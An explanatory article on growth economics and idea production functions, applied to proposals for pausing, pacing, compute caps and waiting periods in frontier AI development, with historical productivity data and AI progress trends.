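# Limits on the rate of technological progress and the case for pausing AI development

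## What do "the rate of technological progress" and "pausing AI" mean?

Technological progress is growth in what people know how to make and do, and its rate is the speed of that growth, usually measured in percent per year. Economists have argued for decades over whether a steady rate can last, since the easiest discoveries tend to come first. A newer argument is about whether governments or companies should hold back only the most capable AI models, known as frontier AI. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on tools for holding these models back, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

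The two arguments are connected because someone who expects AI research to run out of easy ideas soon has less reason to want a pause than someone who expects it to accelerate. A pause would also have different benefits and drawbacks in the two cases.

### Measuring technology

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what very fast progress would do to society, uses "technological progress" broadly, for new technologies, feats of engineering, scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances. That is close to the everyday meaning, but advances as different as penicillin and the transistor have no common unit, so economists measure progress indirectly. They take the growth in an economy's output, subtract what growth in labour and capital accounts for, and treat the remainder, which they call growth in total factor productivity, as technological progress.

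Robert Solow worked out the method in the 1950s. In its common form, output is Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labour, and α is capital's share of output. A is total factor productivity, a multiplier that rises when the same machines and workers produce more. If output grows 3% a year, and growth in capital and labour (weighted by their shares) accounts for 2 percentage points of that, total factor productivity grows about 1%. Solow found that A nearly doubled in the United States between 1909 and 1949. He attributed 87.5% of the rise in output per worker to it, according to the essay *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*.

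Because A is a remainder, it includes whatever nobody measured, such as organisation, the allocation of capital and, in some versions, schooling, as well as inventions. Inventions count only once firms use them. One reader of the essay objected that Venezuela's productivity fell although Venezuelans had not suddenly lost a lot of ideas. The gap between invention and productivity matters a good deal for AI, because a new model can sit in a company's data centre for months without affecting national productivity, even if it is far better than its predecessor. Researchers who study AI progress therefore use other measures instead of A, such as the performance achieved with a given amount of compute (computing power), or the length of the tasks that a model can finish.

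### A ceiling, a speed cap and a rising cost

People who expect progress to hit "limits" may have any of three different things in mind.

A ceiling is a limit on the level a technology can reach. For example, no heat engine can exceed the efficiency that thermodynamics allows for its working temperatures. If the ceiling for AI lies below the abilities that people fear, a pause is not needed to prevent them. A ceiling far above those abilities has no bearing on what to do in the next few years.

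A speed cap is a limit on how fast technology can advance, regardless of how much money is spent. For example, a clinical trial has to wait to see whether patients recover. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, describes a softer cap. Useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the tools for dividing, coordinating and integrating the work of many researchers at once. Better tools can raise this cap over time. While it holds, it guarantees some minimum warning before any given capability arrives and limits how quickly a developer could catch up after a pause. But if a company already has more compute than it can use productively, a rule that removes only the surplus would not slow its progress.

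When progress gets harder, each further percent of improvement takes more research than the last. This doesn't limit the level of technology or the speed of progress, because anyone who raises spending fast enough can keep the old pace. Progress then slows by itself only when the supply of money, chips or people stops growing fast enough. A government that can restrain those inputs can therefore restrain progress.

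### The idea production function

Economists describe the rising cost with an idea production function, an equation that gives the growth rate of technology from research effort and the level of technology already reached. Research effort means the people, compute and money that go into finding new ideas. More of it makes technology grow faster, though perhaps less than in proportion, and a fixed amount of it yields slower growth the further technology has come. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, writes this as

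g = R^λ · A^(−β)

up to a constant that depends on the units. Here g is the growth rate of technology, A its level and R research effort.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate of technology. At λ = 0.5, it multiplies the growth rate by only 1.4, because some researchers pursue the same discovery at the same time. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, they don't get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve, and at β = 2 it cuts that rate to a quarter. Jones gives values of β from roughly 0.2 for computer chips to 3 for the US economy.

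Ideas can get "harder" to find in percentage terms without getting harder to find in absolute terms. This literature defines research productivity as g divided by R, and because g is a percentage, that ratio can fall while every researcher does as well as ever. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* gives the analogy of a company that doubles its sales every year by doubling its sales force. Each salesperson closes $1 million a year throughout, but their "productivity", measured as the growth rate divided by the number of salespeople, halves every year. In absolute steps, the equation is dA/dt = R^λ · A^φ, with φ = 1 − β. When β is between 0 and 1, past discoveries help today's researchers, but percentage growth from a fixed effort still falls. The absolute steps get harder too only when β exceeds 1.

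Now take λ = 1 and β = 2, and suppose that technology grows 2% a year. Then A² grows about 4% a year, and research effort has to grow 4% a year just to offset it. So effort growing at 4% sustains technology growing at 2%. In general the long-run growth rate is λn/β, where n is the growth rate of research effort. (The 4% is not far from life: *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the growth of global research effort at under 5% a year.)

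Suppose instead that effort stays at the level that yields 2% growth today. By the time technology has doubled, A² has quadrupled and growth has fallen to a quarter of that rate, 0.5% a year. The doubling takes 75 years, compared with 35 years at a steady 2%. However large β is, though, growth never reaches zero, and the rising effort needed for progress does not by itself put a ceiling on A. A speed cap of the kind that Epoch AI describes would enter the equation through R, as a limit on how much effort counts.

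### Romer's model and Jones's

Paul Romer's 1990 growth model is the case where λ = 1 and β = 0. In this model, constant effort sustains a constant growth rate indefinitely, because engineers can draw on all earlier knowledge, and the amount each one adds grows in proportion to it. Romer chose this form partly for convenience, and wrote that unending exponential growth "is more like an assumption than a result of the model".

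The assumption implies that more researchers should mean faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrial countries contradicts this. The number of scientists and engineers in research and development in the United States rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million by 1987, but the country's economic growth rate did not rise similarly. Jones's modified model lets β exceed zero. Constant research effort then no longer sustains constant growth, and the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, which ultimately depends on population growth. Growth can still continue if research effort keeps rising, which is how Jones explains why US income per person has grown at around 2% a year for 150 years.

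The effect of a cut in research effort depends on which model is right. In Romer's model, permanently halving effort permanently halves growth, from 2% to 1%. In Jones's model, if effort is halved but then keeps growing at 4% a year, growth drops to 1% at first (with λ = 1), then climbs back towards 2%. Technology ends up about 17 years behind its old path, because that is how long effort takes to double at 4% a year. In a field where effort doubles every year, the same cut would eventually leave technology one year behind, unless effort depends on the technology itself, as it does when AI carries out the research.

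Slowing the *growth* of effort, by contrast, lowers the long-run rate of progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies a model of this type to AI, with compute for experiments as the research input. In that model, if compute grows half as fast, so does the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. The paper acknowledges that the choice of input is contestable, and that it assumes better software alone cannot drive ever faster progress.

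### Pause, pacing, compute cap, waiting period

A pause is a halt to some defined part of frontier AI development, normally the building of more capable models, for a fixed time or until a condition is met. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) stresses that if companies stopped building more capable models tomorrow, people would still use ChatGPT exactly as they do now and businesses would keep finding new uses for it. Total factor productivity could therefore keep rising during a pause. In the equation, a complete pause reduces the effort devoted to frontier capabilities (training compute, experiments, and the work of human and automated researchers) to zero. Lifland and colleagues suggest that a government could enforce a complete pause by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers. Staff would still have ideas and factories would still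 make chips, and the accumulated stock of ideas and chips, ready for use when the pause ends, is called overhang.

Pacing means slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without halting it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes it as choosing how fast development proceeds, and thinks that halting and then restarting from a worse position looks like a blunder. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes the same distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for slowing down. Lifland and colleagues define pacing more broadly, as moderating *when* AIs above a specified capability level appear in a jurisdiction, and the first option they list is a temporary pause. Given these different definitions, Leicht's complaint that no one knows what pacing means in practice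 seems fair.

Larsen and Dean (2026) point out in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a proposal slows AI development only if it reduces an input (training compute, experiment compute, human or automated labour) or makes companies use their inputs less efficiently. Longer safety testing before public release does neither if the company keeps building in the meantime. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also distinguishes delaying release from slowing development.

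A compute cap limits the computing power that a company may use for training or for AI research. It reduces R directly and in several ways, because the same chips train models, run experiments and run the AI agents that help with research. Larsen and Dean would cap the share of a company's compute that goes to improving capabilities, and in their illustration that share falls from 64% to 19%. The effect of such a cut on growth depends on λ. If compute were the only input, growth would immediately drop to about 30% of its former rate with λ = 1, but only to about 55% with λ = 0.5. The effect also depends on how much compute the search for better methods requires. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind two large language models and found that, among those using significant resources, the compute requirement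 doubles each year.

A waiting period is a time after training during which a company may not use a new model to improve its successors. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted 14, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. His proposal would exempt safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The rule limits only the quality of automated research labour, not chips or staff. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, note that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use. The slowdown therefore depends on both how much better the new model is than the old one and how much of the research AI does, and there is no slowdown if AI does none.

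### Three links between limits and a pause

Limits on progress may make a pause unnecessary. AI might have a low ceiling, or costs might rise so steeply that progress slows on its own before AI gains dangerous abilities. A slowdown that comes after those abilities would not help, though, and even with a high β, progress can stay fast for years while research effort is growing quickly.

Limits may also change how much progress a pause gives up. A one-year pause gives up the progress that would have been made that year, which is little in a field that is already slowing and a great deal in one that is speeding up. A speed cap makes this loss hard to make up later, while a large overhang makes it easy, which reduces the lasting loss but also shortens the delay.

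Limits may also change how valuable the time gained is. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants slower capability gains so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Extra time is more valuable when technology moves faster, because people and institutions do not speed up with it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this by imagining twentieth-century history running ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been far riskier. But safety research has its own λ and β, and an extra month helps little if its ideas are hard to find or if researchers cannot look for them without studying the next model. Amodei has written that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's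 "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, because he doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI (make it reliably do what people intend).

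## How fast has technology advanced in the past, and how does AI compare?

Over the past century, total factor productivity in the United States has grown by roughly 0.4% to 2% a year, depending on the period. Several measures of AI grow threefold or more each year. Some economists think that economic growth has been speeding up for thousands of years and could do so again, though the data behind this claim are weak.

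### Population growth as a measure of technology

Nobody recorded economic output in 5000 BC, so researchers studying the very long run start from population estimates. Until about 1800, most people lived barely above subsistence, and better crops or tools mainly increased the population rather than living standards. Population growth can therefore serve as a proxy for technological progress.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model on this idea. In the model, technology sets the number of people that the land can feed, and population always rises to that number. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use the invention, so twice as many people make technology grow twice as fast. These assumptions imply that the percentage growth rate of population is proportional to its size, which is faster than exponential growth,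 where the percentage rate stays constant.

The population estimates Kremer collected run from one million BC to 1990 and fit the prediction well until the last few decades. Population grew by less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, by 0.037% from then to AD 1, by 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600, and by about 2% in the 1960s. In his main regression, which covers 37 periods, each additional billion people is associated with roughly half a percentage point more annual growth.

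Kremer also used a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from one another. By 1500 the Old World, which had the most land and people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then Australia. The Tasmanians had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. The four regions that still had inhabitants ranked in the same order by technology as by land area, which would happen by chance one time in 24. This evidence is only suggestive, because the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming.

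Acceleration of this kind doesn't require ideas to stay equally easy to find. Kremer shows that it can survive in Jones's version of the idea production function, because the number of researchers isn't fixed. Better technology feeds more people, and they find more ideas. The loop broke in the twentieth century, when people in richer societies began to have fewer children. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, as David Roodman notes in a 2020 essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. (Whether AI could restore the loop, by letting companies turn income into researchers, is a question for later.)

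### One accelerating curve, or a few jumps?

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) uses estimates of world output instead of population. It describes history as a series of growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time. In Hanson's preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and it will double every 6.3 years once industry fully dominates. Each mode is more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If the next mode brings a similar jump, the world economy will double about every two weeks.

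This extrapolation uses only three earlier jumps, one of which is from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human economy. The model also fits recent growth poorly. It puts the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2020, when growth should have been halfway between the farming and industrial rates. At that rate, world output would double every 12 or 13 years, but it took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

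Roodman fitted a single curve to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In its simplest form,

growth rate of output = s · Y^B

where Y is world output and s and B are constants. At B = 0 growth is exponential. At any B above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger, and economists call this hyperbolic growth. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55, which means that each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 19 years, the next three take 13, 9 and 6 years. The times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 41 years, at which point output is infinite. Roodman's full model, which allows for random shocks such as plagues and wars, puts the median date of this divergence at 2047, give or take 16 years.

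Infinite output is impossible, so the curve must fail before 2047, when it would reach infinity. Roodman notes that inventions take time to spread, which rules out infinite output but still allows very fast growth. When he added depletable natural resources to the model, output collapsed instead of exploding. He concludes that the human economy is unstable, and he doesn't treat 2047 as a forecast.

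Earlier predictions of when growth would become infinite have a poor record. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal production and wrote that progress would become a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve on which world population becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, apparently choosing the day as a joke. Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola went to infinity in 2004.

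Roodman also tested his model by fitting it only to the data before a given date and comparing its predictions with what happened next. The industrial revolution was too abrupt for a smooth curve, with output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 each above the 90th percentile of what the model predicted. Growth since 1990 has been slower than it predicted.

### Garfinkel's critique

A worse problem is that the data are partly guesses, so researchers who test growth models on them are partly testing those guesses. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. Many of the later figures come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who defended their estimate for AD 1 partly by arguing that it fitted an exponentially rising curve.

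Garfinkel then asked whether growth was accelerating before the industrial revolution. Using population data up to 1700, he estimated that the exponent B was between roughly −0.2 and 0.5, so he couldn't rule out plain exponential growth. Adding the later data makes B clearly positive, but a single increase in the growth rate around the industrial revolution would also make it positive. He thinks a single increase explains the evidence at least as well as growth that had been accelerating since the invention of farming.

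Archaeology gives him some support. Researchers can estimate past population growth from the number of human traces that radiocarbon dating assigns to each period. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* finds that long-term growth was 0.04% a year through most of the past 12,000 years, and that societies taking up farming grew no faster than foragers. *The lost millennium* reports that estimated population growth between AD 1 and 1000 averaged only 0.033% a year, slower than in the fifth millennium BC.

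Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, as Kremer found, even though any value above zero produces a singularity. Roodman is right, and Garfinkel's range includes such values. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argued in the same discussion that throwing out the bad data removes only one piece of evidence for acceleration. He added that the most reliable data, those after 1500, show growth speeding up continuously. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries could produce the same pattern.

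I̶n̶ the end Roodman accepted that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, while noting that Hanson's episodes also lead to an enormous acceleration.

Garfinkel seems right that the ancient data can't establish a law of acceleration. Still, growth rose enormously at least once, over the centuries around the industrial revolution. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether forecasters should give more weight to the long acceleration or to the recent stagnation. The case for a pause therefore can't rely on a date extrapolated from hyperbolic growth. But a century of steady growth in rich countries doesn't rule out another jump.

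### A century of US productivity

Data for the twentieth century are much better, and they show a slowdown. Robert Gordon, an economist known for his pessimism about future growth, estimates that US total factor productivity grew 1.89% a year from 1920 to 1970 and 0.57% from 1970 to 1994. Growth recovered to 1.03% from 1994 to 2004, as businesses adopted computers and the internet, then fell to 0.4% from 2004 to 2014 (figures from Daily Quiddity, *Tech Slowdown Threatens the American Dream*, 2016). Technology would double in 37 years at the 1920–1970 rate and in 174 years at the 2004–2014 rate.

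Gordon argues that productivity growth from 1920 to 1970 was exceptional. Electricity, the internal combustion engine and the many inventions that followed from them transformed homes, factories and transport, and a country can go through that transformation only once. Writing for the IMF in 2016, he estimated that output per hour grew 2.82% a year in those decades, more than a percentage point faster than before or after. Education and investment contributed about as much to growth in the other periods, so he attributes the difference to innovation.

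Some critics reply that the slowdown is partly an illusion, because official statistics miss the value of free services such as online search and maps. But mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if it has got worse, and Gordon thinks it was worse before 1970. He writes in the IMF article that the statistics of that time largely missed clean running water, indoor bathrooms and the steep fall in infant mortality from 22% in 1890. In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), Chad Syverson estimates that the slowdown after 2004 had cost the United States about $3 trillion a year in output by 2015, much more than most estimates of what free digital services are worth.

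*The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* (Gordon, 2014) predicted that output per hour would grow 1.3% a year for 25 to 40 years after 2007. Output per hour in the private nonfarm business sector grew by an average of about 1.6% a year from 2021 to 2025, though single years ranged from −1.6% to 3.0%, according to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). Total factor productivity grew 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). After much talk of a revival in early 2026, the bureau cut its estimate of first-quarter growth in output per hour to an annualised 0.3%, according to Quartz (2026). These figures do not yet show a clear effect from AI.

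### Single technologies

National productivity is an average over everything from haircuts to computer chips, and some technologies improve far faster than the average. The best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows roughly 41% a year. (The research effort needed to keep this up has grown steeply as well.)

Wright's law is older. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, reported that aircraft became cheaper by a constant percentage with every doubling of the total number built:

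cost = c · X^(−w)

Here X is cumulative production, c is a constant and w measures how fast producers learn. If w is 0.32, each doubling of X cuts the cost by 20%. Economists call the resulting line an experience curve.

Moore's law predicts that a technology's cost falls exponentially over time, while Wright's law predicts that it falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy et al., 2013) tested both laws on 62 technologies by fitting each law to the early data and predicting the rest. Wright's law did slightly better. The two are hard to separate because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every two years, a 20% fall in cost per doubling is also a 20% fall every two years.

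The difference matters for a pause, though, because stopping production and research would stop progress that depends on them, but not progress that simply comes with time. We can't tell from a smooth historical trend which kind of progress it reflects, because it contains no long period in which that work stopped.

*How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2016) treats the costs of 53 technologies as random walks around a steady trend, so forecast errors grow with the length of the forecast. One commenter on Garfinkel's essay saw many curves in these two papers that flatten out like an S, while another saw very few. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who predicts a merger of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s, accepts that individual technologies level off. Fisher and Severini explain his view that new ones take over and keep the total growing exponentially. That may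 hold for computing as a whole, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular method of building AI will keep improving.

*Technological Improvement Rate Predictions for All Technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2021) sorts nearly all US patents into 1,757 technology domains and estimates each domain's rate of improvement from how central its patents are in the network of citations. More than 80% of the domains improve by less than 25% a year. The fastest, mostly in software, exceed 100%. These rates are statistical predictions, since nobody has measured performance directly in most of the domains.

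Progress can also come in jumps. Katja Grace's *Discontinuous Progress in History* (2020), a study for AI Impacts, looked at 37 technological trends and found ten events that each delivered more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Nuclear weapons, measured by explosive energy per kilogram, were among them. Such jumps are uncommon, but if a pause is supposed to begin when a model reaches some threshold, a jump could carry a model past it without warning.

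### How fast AI is improving

One input to AI progress is training compute, the number of calculations used to build a model. Epoch AI estimates that it grew by a factor of 4 to 5 a year at the frontier between 2010 and 2024. Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given result. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predict text, and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, though the 95% interval is wide, at 5 to 14 months.

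The prices customers pay to use AI models reflect the combined effect of better methods, cheaper chips and competition. *LLM Inference Prices Have Fallen Rapidly but Unequally Across Tasks* (Cottier et al., 2025) tracked the price of using the cheapest model that could reach a given score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. That price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and score, with a median of 50.

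METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on each task, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon means that the model has even odds on tasks that take a person two hours, not that it works for two hours. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. It later corrected an error that had inflated recent values by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Fast Is Autonomous AI Cyber Capability Advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires 80% success. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because its test has too few long tasks, and the best models had reached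 that limit by spring 2026.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

| Quantity | Yearly factor | Caveat |
|---|---|---|
| World output in the farming era (Hanson) | 1.0008 | Rests on guesses about ancient population |
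| World output, 2000–2019 (Open Philanthropy) | 1.04 | Includes growth in population and capital |
| US total factor productivity, 1920–1970 (Daily Quiddity) | 1.019 | An exceptional period, according to Gordon |
| US total factor productivity, 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | 1.008 | One year, preliminary |
| Most patent domains (Singh and colleagues) | Below 1.25 | Predicted from patents |
| Transistors per chip (Moore's law) | 1.4 | Required rising research effort |
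| AI training compute (Epoch AI) | 4 to 5 | An input, driven partly by spending |
| Algorithmic progress (Ho and colleagues) | About 3 | Range of 1.8 to 5; data end in 2023 |
| Fall in price of a fixed AI capability (Cottier and colleagues) | 9 to 900, median 50 | Depends heavily on the task |
| 50% time horizon (METR) | 3.6 since 2019, 17 since 2024 | Second figure predates the correction; test now too short |
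| Epoch Capabilities Index | None; 14 points a year | Points have no natural unit |

### Benchmark trends and productivity trends

AI algorithms improve threefold in a year, but they have not tripled productivity across the economy, which would take 138 years at the 2025 growth rate. The table therefore doesn't show that AI progresses hundreds of times faster than the rest of technology.

One reason is that a benchmark's designers choose its scale. The time horizon grows exponentially while the Epoch index grows by a roughly constant number of points, even though both cover mostly the same models. Neither scale measures how much more useful a model has become. Total factor productivity has a clearer meaning because it values output at market prices.

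An industry's effect on national productivity also depends on its size. According to an analysis in a Cato Institute volume, the industries that make information technology produced only 2.5% of US output over the postwar period, yet they accounted for most of the growth in total factor productivity after the slowdown of the 1970s. A 20% rise in productivity in an industry of that size adds only about half a percentage point to national productivity growth that year. AI can have a larger effect when other industries use it well, but they need time to reorganise their work, and tasks that AI can't do may hold them back.

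Growth in training compute isn't comparable to growth in total factor productivity, which leaves out increases in inputs. A company that spends four times as much on chips has mostly increased its inputs.

Algorithmic progress is a better match for Moore's law and the patent estimates, since all three describe how well a technology performs a particular function. By that comparison AI is advancing very fast, as chips took more than three years to improve threefold under Moore's law. But AI's pace is not entirely exceptional, because Singh and colleagues estimate similar rates for the fastest software domains.

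While these trends last, they give a rough idea of how much progress a delay postpones. If the time horizon doubles every four months, holding back a new model for 60 days postpones a gain of about 40% in task length. The trends can't show how much of that gain would happen anyway under a pause, because AI companies were rapidly increasing their research effort throughout the period covered.

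## Are new ideas getting harder to find?

In most fields that economists have measured, maintaining the same percentage rate of improvement takes more research every decade. According to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Critics mostly accept that research has expanded enormously, but they disagree about whether ideas have become scarcer, and so about whether other fields, including AI, will follow the same pattern.

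### Measuring effort and output

The study analyzes research with the kind of accounting that Solow used for output. It calculates research productivity in many fields to see whether that productivity stays constant, as in Romer's model, or falls, as Jones (one of the study's four authors) had argued.

To measure effort, Bloom and colleagues divide spending on research and development by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. The result is the number of highly educated people the budget could hire. Dividing by earnings keeps rising salaries from being counted as rising effort. An OECD chapter on the subject notes that the result is not a headcount, because some of the money buys equipment and materials.

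The study measures output differently in each field. For chips, it uses growth in transistor density, which is 35% a year with continuous compounding (a doubling every two years). For crops, it uses growth in yield per acre, and for the whole economy, it uses growth in total factor productivity. For medicine, it uses the years of life saved as fewer people die of a disease. Data on research spending for individual diseases is hard to find, so the study measures effort by the number of publications or clinical trials.

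It helps to look at both single fields and the whole economy because either measure can mislead on its own. National figures can mislead if a growing economy spreads its researchers over more products while the number working on each product stays the same. Studying one product at a time avoids that problem, but it can miss new fields replacing old ones, as electric power replaced steam. National figures include both the old fields and the new ones.

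### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

In the working-paper version of their study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) find that US research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Nearly all of that fall comes from the rise in effort, with slower economy-wide productivity growth accounting for less than a factor of two. At this rate, the United States has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep its economy growing at the same pace.

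The table gives the working paper's results by field. For crops, the first figure counts only research on better seeds, and the second adds research on crop protection, such as pesticides. For diseases, the first figure uses all publications as the measure of effort, and the second uses only clinical trials.

| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.1% | 3.4 |
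| Transistor density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% | 7.2 or 4.5 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | −7.3% or −4.4% | 6.3 or 3.8 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | −6.1% or −3.3% | 6.8 or 3.7 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | −3.4% or +1.3% | 2.5 or −0.9 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | – |
| Cancer | 1975–2006 | −0.6% or −5.1% | – |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | −6.8% or −10.1% | – |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | −3.7% or −7.2% | – |
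| Listed firms, by sales | Three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

The size of the decline in chip research productivity depends on whose research is counted and how output is measured, but all the estimates in Bui's (2025) lecture slides on the published paper show a decline. Narrower and broader definitions of semiconductor research give declines by a factor of 8 to 26. Using the industry's total factor productivity instead of transistor counts gives 5 to 13, and counting only Intel's research gives 347.

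The trend in medicine is less uniform. Cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then less so. Each clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. Bloom and colleagues think that ideas in some areas may get easier to find before they get harder. Bui asks whether the same could be true of young technologies such as AI. If so, evidence from mature fields would make AI research look harder than it is.

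To check whether these cases are typical, the study examines publicly traded US firms. Among 469 firms followed over three decades, research productivity fell by a factor of 9.2 on average. About 12% of the firms became more productive at research, and only 4% stayed roughly constant. The main sample leaves out decades in which a firm's sales shrank, which could bias the result, but including such firms with their growth set to 1% still gives a decline by a factor of 7.9. Bui's slides also report that research productivity falls 6% a year in census data on manufacturers, even when research is measured by the number of scientists instead of spending.

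Better measurement of output is unlikely to reverse these results. If research productivity in chips had stayed constant, 18 times the effort would have produced 18 times the growth rate, or 630% a year instead of 35%. Correcting for a percentage point or two of missed growth each year would close almost none of that gap.

### Why β is so low for chips

The exponent β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 17 times larger for the whole economy than for chips. Yet research productivity fell *faster* in chips. When growth is steady and λ equals 1 (so researchers don't duplicate each other's work), β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which the technology grows. Bui works this out as 6.8/35 ≈ 0.2 for chips and 5.1/1.5 = 3.4 for the economy. (Jones's later figure for the economy, given earlier, is 3.)

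So the difference comes almost entirely from how fast the technology grew. Transistor density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while research productivity halved about four times, so each doubling took only about 15% more researchers than the one before. Total factor productivity has doubled less than twice since the 1930s, while research productivity across the economy has halved more than five times. With β at 3.4, keeping growth at the same rate takes about ten times as many researchers after each doubling of the economy's technology.

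Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity in chips fell so quickly because the industry expanded its research so much. Chips are useful almost everywhere and each doubling cost little more than the last, so companies had good reason to keep hiring researchers, and they used up the easier improvements sooner.

Some of the gap in β is only a matter of units. If engineers rated chips by the square of their transistor count, measured growth would double to 70% a year and β would halve to 0.1, even though the research was the same. This is a serious problem for comparing β for chips with β for AI, where the designers of a benchmark choose its scale. The growth in effort needed to hold a trend steady doesn't depend on the scale. It equals β times the growth rate, or about 7% a year for chips and 5% for the economy, so the two look much alike by this measure.

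A steady trend also isn't enough to estimate λ and β separately. If λ were 0.5 instead of 1, the same chip data would imply a β of 0.1 instead of 0.2. The data determine only the ratio λ/β, called the returns to research effort, or r. This is the number of times a technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once, and it is about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the economy. (A later section covers its value for AI software, which matters a great deal for whether AI research can speed itself up.) But the immediate effect of a sudden cut in research depends on λ alone, so a government can't use these results to predict how sharply progress would slow in the first months of a compute cap.

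### Easy ideas and the burden of knowledge

The simplest explanation is that researchers find the easy ideas first. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* describes a 1997 model by Samuel Kortum in which research is a random search, and an invention has value only if it beats the best one so far. If every attempt has the same distribution of outcomes, the second attempt has a 50% chance of setting a record, and the hundredth has a 1% chance. The chance falls because the standard keeps rising, even though the researchers are as good as ever and the supply of ideas hasn't shrunk. People who study drug research call their version of this the "better than the Beatles" problem, since a new drug has to improve on all the old ones, which patients can still take.

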